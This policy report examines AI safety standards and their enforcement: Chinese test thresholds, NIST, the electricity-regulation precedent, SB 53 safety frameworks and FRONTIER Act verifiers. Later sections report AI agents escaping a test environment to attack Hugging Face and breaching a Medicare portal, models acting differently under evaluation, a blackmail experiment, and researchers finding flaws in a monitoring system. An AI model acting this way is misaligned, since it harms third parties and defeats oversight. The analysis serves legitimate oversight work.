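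The rules require organisations to register if they offer a generative AI service to the public, but exempt those that only develop or use the technology. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering.

The tests come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it published TC260-003, a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document on 1 November 2025 and kept its main pass marks. The "T" means the standard is officially a recommendation, but the regulator uses it to judge applications, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get registered.

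| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

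The last two tests conflict because a filter that blocks more forbidden questions may also block more legitimate ones. Suppose a company's model gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 test questions (93%), which is a pass, and refuses 294 of the 300 forbidden questions (98%). It still fails if it refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate questions (8%), perhaps because its filter blocks any mention of Chinese history. The limit is 5%, or 15 questions.

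The company then loosens the filter. The model now refuses only 12 legitimate questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 forbidden ones (94%), three short of the 285 it needs, so it fails the other test. To pass both, the company has to make the filter more accurate instead of just stricter or looser.

Few AI laws contain numbers this clear. A company can run the tests before it applies and predict much of the result, but good scores do not guarantee registration because the regulator can still do its own testing. American companies had no such numbers when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

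### What the Chinese tests leave out

The tests mainly concern a model's output. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism or violence.

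The pass marks don't measure whether a model can break into computers, deceive its testers or give an amateur real help with a pathogen. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a single set of working instructions for making a pathogen could cause an outbreak.

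A model can also fail completely on one risk and still get a high average score. If 25 of the 1,000 test questions concern terrorism and the model answers all 25 badly, it can score 97.5%. A standard for catastrophic risks would need a separate pass mark for each risk and a method that measures what people can do with the model's help.

China's speed is less impressive because its subject was easier. The government had already decided what people may say online, and a reviewer can judge most answers by reading them, but nobody can tell by reading answers whether a model would help an amateur grow a virus.

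### NIST's voluntary standards in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework covers how an organisation should govern, identify, measure and manage risks. It sets no pass-or-fail thresholds, and federal law does not require companies to follow it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST.

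States can still give NIST's work legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows the latest version of NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST could change the scope of this legal defence by revising a document that is officially voluntary.

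Politicians can also alter NIST's framework, so a voluntary standard from a government agency is not automatically neutral. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

NIST would be a sensible choice to develop tests for a licensing regime, because it has long experience of measurement and no stake in enforcement cases. Another body would have to make the tests binding, and American electricity regulation is a model for this.

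### The electricity precedent

American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards for decades. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, and two years later Congress made such standards mandatory.

The law gives the drafting to an industry-based organisation and the final approval to the government. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, decides whether they become binding. A standard goes through these steps:

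1. A team of specialists, mostly from the industry, drafts it and publishes it for comment.
2. Power companies, large customers and others vote. The draft needs two-thirds support, with the votes weighted by segment of the industry.
3. NERC's independent board adopts it and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves it or sends it back. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself.

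In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC proposed and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. Power companies therefore had binding rules while NERC was still improving many of them.

The system can be quick when FERC insists. In April 2013, gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November, eight months after its order.

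It can also be very slow. After a freeze in 2011 caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but NERC relied on voluntary guidance for years. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather requirements in August 2021, six months after another freeze in Texas killed more than 200 people.

Under an AI version of the NERC model, developers, security specialists and independent scientists would draft standards, and a federal agency would approve them. The agency would need less expertise than if it drafted the standards itself, and it could still reject weak ones. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, might provide some of the drafters, but it would need far more outsiders before it could fill NERC's role.

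NERC's voting system would not transfer well to AI. Well over a thousand organisations fall under NERC's standards, and their interests differ. There may be only six large frontier developers, so if they alone voted and a standard needed two-thirds support, any three of them could block it. An AI body would have to give outsiders enough votes to prevent this or let its board adopt standards that the industry had rejected.

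Electricity standards are also based on firmer knowledge than AI safety standards are. Engineers can calculate how much power a line can carry and study previous blackouts. NERC's specialists argue much more about cost and details than about whether a test measures the right thing.

### Industry influence and public participation

The best argument for private standard-setting is that the companies' engineers know things that officials don't. The Commission made this argument to the Ombudsman when it rejected stricter rules on conflicts of interest for JTC 21. Members of the Commission's own expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

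That is a good reason to let developers take part, but it does not justify keeping their participation secret. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings forbids participants from revealing without permission who said what or whom the speakers work for. The committee's online platform shows which national organisation appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission says it does not have a list of employers either.

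According to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 that big technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see the members' interests or the minutes of their meetings. The Commission answered with a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

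The survey does not settle the dispute, because its results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant whose clients include a technology company. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years and draft the text, while a charity may send a volunteer to some of the meetings.

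Consumer and worker groups were able to take part. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU gives ANEC, Small Business Standards and the equivalent organisations for workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not just those for AI. These groups still name the cost and length of the process as obstacles.

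On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the employer and paying clients of each expert who drafts the standards would be an easy first step. It would exclude nobody, and readers could see whether the people who drafted a weak requirement would benefit from it.

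### Standards behind a paywall

People usually have to buy technical standards, even those with legal effect. The online shop iTeh Standards, in its listing *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers EN 18286 for download only after purchase. The price matters little to a large developer, but more to a journalist or small charity that wants to check whether the standards protect the public and may need to read a dozen of them.

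Following a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, but it says this applies only after they are cited in the Official Journal. It refuses to release the committee's working papers, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot see which arguments the committee had already rejected, or who made them.

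Standards bodies rely on sales of their standards for some of their funding, but NERC publishes its standards for free and gets most of its budget from fees that electricity customers ultimately pay. A levy on frontier developers could fund AI standards in the same way.

### Writing standards before the science is settled

Standards committees are good at recording what most experts already accept. They are much less suited to questions that divide experts, because members can usually agree only on vague text or the least demanding option. A test may then look authoritative merely because a committee published it.

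None of the existing texts sets a measured limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon. EN 18286 governs a company's procedures, and the EU code requires developers to justify their own limits. China's standard sets numbers, but for content that a person can assess.

A standards body could still do useful work on frontier models now. For studies with amateurs, it could standardise how testers recruit participants, how many attempts participants get and what counts as success. Two laboratories could then test the same model and compare their results. As the evidence improved, the regulator could choose a limit and the standards body could update the method.

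A legislature or a regulator should still set the limit. The approving agency should also have the power to write the standard itself when the committee misses its deadline, a power that FERC lacks and the Commission has hardly used.

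## When developers write their own standards

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that leave large frontier developers to write most of the content of their own safety standards. Each law requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with tests, thresholds and safeguards that they choose themselves.

None of these laws requires a licence, but a licensing authority could take the same approach and license any developer that wrote a framework and kept to it. The disputes since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 give some idea of how well that would work.

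### What the state laws require

The central section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), lists ten topics for a developer's framework. They include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model internally.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the section does not prescribe the approach. For example, a developer could write that it hires outside assessors when it considers them useful.

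Other duties in SB 53 leave less room for choice. A large developer must:

- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
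- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much the same structure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both require large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

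The California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that it wanted more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

### From a risk to a safeguard

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, shows how much a developer decides for itself. The table follows its treatment of cyberattacks.

| Step | What SB 53 requires | What OpenAI chose |
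|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cover catastrophic risks, as the law defines them | Track cybersecurity as a category of its own |
| Test | Describe how it assesses models, and publish a summary of the results | Its own evaluations, with judgements by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Threshold | Describe the thresholds, which may have several tiers | Two levels, "High" and "Critical" |
| Safeguard | Describe the safeguards that follow from the results | At High, protections against theft, misuse and misbehaviour by the model; at Critical, a halt to further development |
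| Release | Describe how it reviews the results and safeguards before deciding | No release at High until the safeguards are in place |

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

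OpenAI wrote those definitions, and under SB 53 it could have written much weaker ones. A developer could classify a model as dangerous only if it can shut down a national power grid unaided, and apply no safeguards to models below that level. A court might reject such a framework, because the law refers to thresholds for identifying models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". But developers would still have a lot of freedom to set thresholds that are less than prudent without being absurd.

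### Dropping a promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In it, the company promised to apply certain safeguards or pause development if a model reached a given level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause when the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Such a change would not in itself break SB 53, even if the policy were the company's framework under the law. A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs nobody's approval, and the relevant section of the law sets no test for the justification. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison suggests that the rule is similar in New York and Illinois.

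A developer that released a model without the safeguards it had promised, then rewrote the promise a week later, would have broken the law during that week. It would have complied if it had rewritten the promise before the release.

The 30-day period also lets a developer release a model after changing its framework but before publishing the new text. If it changed the framework on 1 March and released a model on 5 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish. The change might appear in the report that accompanies the model, since the developer has to summarise there what it did to follow its framework. The section has no rule for which version binds the developer in the meantime.

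Even the duty to publish a justification may not have applied to Anthropic. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. She says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these policies.

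SB 53's ban on misleading statements still has some effect on voluntary policies. A developer could break it by falsely claiming, in any document, to have a safeguard in place against a catastrophic risk. But openly abandoning a promise would not by itself break the ban, because it is not a false statement.

Anthropic's reasons for the change matter for any law that relies on such promises. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

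A footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy had already allowed for this, saying the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or came close to, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards (Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). A legal minimum for every developer would remove much of this problem, at least among the companies it covered. Requiring each company to keep its own promise would not, because the company with the strictest promise would still be at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

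### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project claimed the release had violated SB 53 because OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards its framework required at that level.

OpenAI had applied some of the safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitoring users' activity, and sending high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures mainly protect against people who misuse the model. The complaint was about safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research.

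OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It argued that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

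This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. And if the framework was ambiguous, the company interpreted it in its own favour at release, when it had most to gain.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He is not neutral, since the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode among the bill's sources. Gallagher writes that two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording clear.

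No official appears to have ruled on the complaint. The California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation remains unproven, and other developers still don't know whether ambiguity in a framework is a defence.

SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could rely on that exemption if it was wrong to say it had complied with its framework. The section has no such exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest mistake might not protect a developer that failed to comply.

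It is also uncertain which of a company's documents a court would treat as its framework. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. TensorFeed, a minor news site, describes a separate OpenAI governance framework that refers to SB 53 and the European code. If OpenAI has designated that document as its framework under SB 53, violating the Preparedness Framework would not automatically violate the law. A law could settle this by requiring each developer to identify its binding framework and list any other safety policies it does not consider binding.

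### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's argument over autonomy became harder to make in July 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

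Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston accepted that the wording left room for dispute. The framework referred to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had crossed the threshold, but it promised a technical report.

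So even after an attack on another company, outsiders could not tell from the framework's wording whether the developer had to stop. The developer could change this by naming in advance a few demonstrations that would trigger a halt, such as breaking out of a secure test environment.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

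The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026), so a breach of SB 53 could still matter as an unlawful practice. But the state's choice of claims suggests that its older, broader laws were at least as useful as the one it wrote for frontier AI.

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

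### Why vague promises are safer to make

Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of outside testing before each release, then releases a model after 180. Another promises "appropriate" testing and releases a model after 20 hours. The first has plainly broken its framework, but to act against the second, an official would have to prove that 20 hours was inappropriate. The law would therefore be easier to enforce against the developer that did nine times as much testing.

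A lawyer advising the first company would tell it to delete the number. Deleting it would harm the public beyond the loss of one promise, because precise commitments are also the easiest for outsiders to check.

xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually precise commitment. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That happened before SB 53 took effect, but it shows what a number does for outsiders. They needed only the score and the limit to see the conflict, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on the meaning of a phrase.

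Numerical limits also have a weakness, because a developer that chooses both the test and the pass mark can easily adjust its model to pass. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit, though there is no evidence that xAI adjusted the model to pass.

Meta's framework is much harder to check. Ayobami quotes its definition of a high-risk model as one that gives "significant uplift" towards carrying out a threat but doesn't fully enable anyone to do so. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a 20% improvement in an amateur's success rate is significant, and Meta could defend either answer.

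A legislature could make precise commitments less risky for developers by setting a common minimum and treating any promise beyond it as voluntary. Anthropic's use of two documents would then be fairly harmless, because its binding document would have to meet the minimum. The company could make more ambitious promises in the other document without risking a fine for breaking them.

### The argument for leaving the content to developers

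Developers know the most about their own models. Ayobami, who wants binding rules, accepts that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate a model's abilities and the effect of its safeguards.

According to Gallagher, the AI policy writer Dean Ball similarly considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards. If a state required a poor test by law, every developer would have to spend money on it, and some might stop looking for a better one.

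Publication also lets outsiders compare developers and notice when one falls behind. In the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a small watchdog group was able to check the new model's safety report against the company's framework within days, which no outsider could have done before companies published frameworks.

Comparing companies' standards is of limited use when each company defines its own terms. Google's framework, for example, promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

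Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations still applied. It later said it had run additional evaluations. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, but she does not prove it.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. But one of the ten topics the developer must cover in its own safety framework is how it decides which modifications are substantial, so the developer helps to decide when it must publish a report.

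The main objection to relying on developers' frameworks is that requiring developers to follow them sets no minimum for what they must contain. Johnston described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Auditing would not fix this, because an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework.

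This objection is stronger than the defence. As with private verifiers, expertise is a good reason to let developers choose the testing methods but a weak reason to let them set the limit. A strict limit can also cost a developer money.

American bank regulation separates setting a test from running it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Ayobami explains, banks designed their own scenarios for testing whether they could survive a recession. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve began setting the scenarios, so a weak bank could no longer make itself look strong by choosing a mild recession. Banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses.

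Ayobami proposes something similar for AI. Regulators would define each level of risk by listing things a model can do. A model might reach the third of four levels, for instance, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at an AI company. At that level, the developer would have to reduce the risk before release. If the developer expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next round of tests, it would have to stop development until it had safeguards. The developer would still run most of the tests.

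The list would need frequent revision, and developers might argue that a model could do something close to a listed task but not the task itself. The proposal therefore also covers any unlisted task of equal difficulty or danger. Applying that rule requires some judgement, but officials and developers would at least be arguing about the same levels.

A licensing authority could also let a developer strengthen the safeguards in its framework at once but require approval before weakening them. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade the authority before dropping its pledge, and could have argued that competitors had made the pledge pointless. The authority could have tested that claim, and could have tightened the competitors' licences instead.

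### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. Its text describes it as a joint commitment and a statement of principles, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The companies agreed to hold themselves voluntarily to "robust internal controls", and the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

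The accord is weaker than the state laws because no official can penalise a company for ignoring it. A developer could also defend its measures as "robust" after almost any failure. The companies were still setting dates for the controls and audits in December, so they appear to have signed before agreeing on a timetable.

The accord could still be useful if the companies turned "robust internal controls" into specific measures and published them. A frontier developer that then lied about having those measures in place could violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The developer would still be free to withdraw from the accord.

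## Inspectors, auditors and licensed verifiers

A safety standard has little effect unless someone outside the company can find out when the company breaks it. Officials have six main ways to learn of a breach.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports from the developer | Test results, safeguards, release plans | Anything the developer leaves out or has not noticed |
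| Incident reports | Accidents and thefts that the developer has discovered | Accidents that nobody has discovered |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment, ignored warnings | Failures that employees do not know about or are afraid to report |
| Tests of the model | What the model does under test | Abilities the testers fail to bring out, and behaviour that changes outside the test |
| Audits of documents | Skipped steps, missing records, contradictions | Decisions that nobody wrote down, and false records |
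| Resident inspectors | Daily practice, informal decisions, raw logs | Work outside their access, or more material than they can read |

### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, researched public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

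The table compares that breach with the attack on Hugging Face three weeks later. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates for the second column.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June, Australian time | 11–13 July |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, while reviewing old records | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
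| OpenAI identifies its agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Notice to the Australian government | 10 September | Not applicable |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States. OpenAI discovered the breach up to 55 days later and emailed the agency at least 29 days after that. It attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

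A legal deadline could have shortened the second delay. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, so it could not wait to complete its investigation. If OpenAI knew enough on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it emailed the Australians.

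But the bill might not have covered the Medicare breach. The breach would probably count only as "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define, and OpenAI could argue that a minor intrusion into a statistics website did not qualify. Any report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill imposes no general duty to warn the victim.

OpenAI did not detect the breach for the first 55 days, so a reporting deadline would not have helped during that time. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so the evidence was already in its records. The Australian government had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* reported that the government's investigation would examine why. A safety standard could require developers to search their agents' logs for unauthorised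 access within, for example, a week. Inspectors could then check the search without waiting for an accident.

The government also lost time after OpenAI emailed it. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, nine days after the email. A regulator that requires reports within 72 hours therefore also needs staff on duty to read them.

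OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, along with six incidents that did not include the Medicare one. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which seems to allow for this kind of delay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. No court has tested that number. Under a mandatory system, officials could have counted incidents as developers reported them, instead of compiling them for a lawsuit.

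### Models that behave differently under test

Testing a model can reveal dangers before anyone is harmed, but passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent breaks into a system once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching this. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a week, it will break into about 100 systems weekly.

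That calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way everywhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects their behaviour. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, testers could run a million tasks and still learn little about how it behaves with customers.

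Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that many evaluations for "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden aims, relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model evidence of a user's affair and closed off its other options until it resorted to blackmail. The experiment showed that the model could blackmail someone, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

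A regulator can reduce both errors by comparing test results with records of real use. If a model breaks rules in 1 of 1,000 ordinary tasks but in none of 10,000 test tasks, the test is probably missing something. Whoever makes this comparison needs access to the developer's internal logs, which outside testers usually lack.

Automated monitoring helps with the volume of logs, but inspectors also have to test the monitor. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

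### Documents, employees and resident inspectors

An audit of documents is cheaper than testing a model and can cover more of a company's work. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

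All of that evidence came from Anthropic. A reviewer who relies on the developer for evidence can notice that an answer contradicts the report, but may not know which document to ask for. By the time a reviewer publishes, the developer may also have released another model. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November.

Employees can tell an inspector where to look. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But the July text has no section protecting whistleblowers from dismissal. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and ARI's blueprint would protect people who disclose violations.

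Employees who share information with outside inspectors need protection. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

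Resident inspectors can talk to those employees every day and see decisions before anyone writes a report. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent supervisory teams for the largest banks. A permanent presence matters because reconstructing events afterwards is slow. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

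METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Each researcher would have had to read nearly 500 an hour to finish in six eight-hour days. The researchers instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One researcher said these agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

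A regulator's own staff will also need AI systems to search a developer's records, and they should check a random sample of the records by hand to estimate how much those systems miss.

### Compliance and adequacy

An outside examiner may have to assess both whether a developer complied with its own framework and whether that framework is adequate. Suppose the framework promises 50 hours of outside testing before each release. Timesheets can mostly settle whether the testers worked those hours, but not whether 50 hours is enough to find the dangers.

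The FRONTIER Act assigns compliance audits and judgments of adequacy to different parties. The yearly auditor would need demonstrated competence but no government licence. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge adequacy.

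ARI would also separate the two jobs, but would keep government permanently in charge of judging whether a framework is adequate. It reasons that whoever makes that judgement also shapes the next set of standards. The argument is strong because a private verifier's decision to pass a framework affects people who have no contract with the verifier and cannot replace it.

### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

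The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the life of a verifier in some detail.

1. **Application.** The organisation submits a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It also explains how it will prescribe corrections, keep its methods up to date and staff the work.
2. **Licence.** The under secretary of commerce for AI security must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels may advise on this.
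3. **Access.** The developer must provide unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. It may impose narrow security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access.
4. **Report.** At least every six months, the verifier sends its findings to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer therefore cannot negotiate over a draft that officials have never seen, unless the verifier shares one informally.
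5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the findings. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
6. **Referral.** If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

If a verifier delivered its report on 1 March, the developer would have to answer by 15 March and the verifier would have to judge the answer by 22 March. The developer would then send officials a full response by 31 March and publish a redacted version of the report. Under this timetable, the developer would not automatically have to stop using the model in the meantime.

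The bill also requires a verifier to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information or new abilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The under secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

The 72-hour limit for referrals starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion. If a verifier saw warning signs on 1 June and debated them until 20 June, its referral would be due on 23 June. The under secretary's rules could prevent this delay by requiring a verifier to report a serious suspicion before it finishes its analysis.

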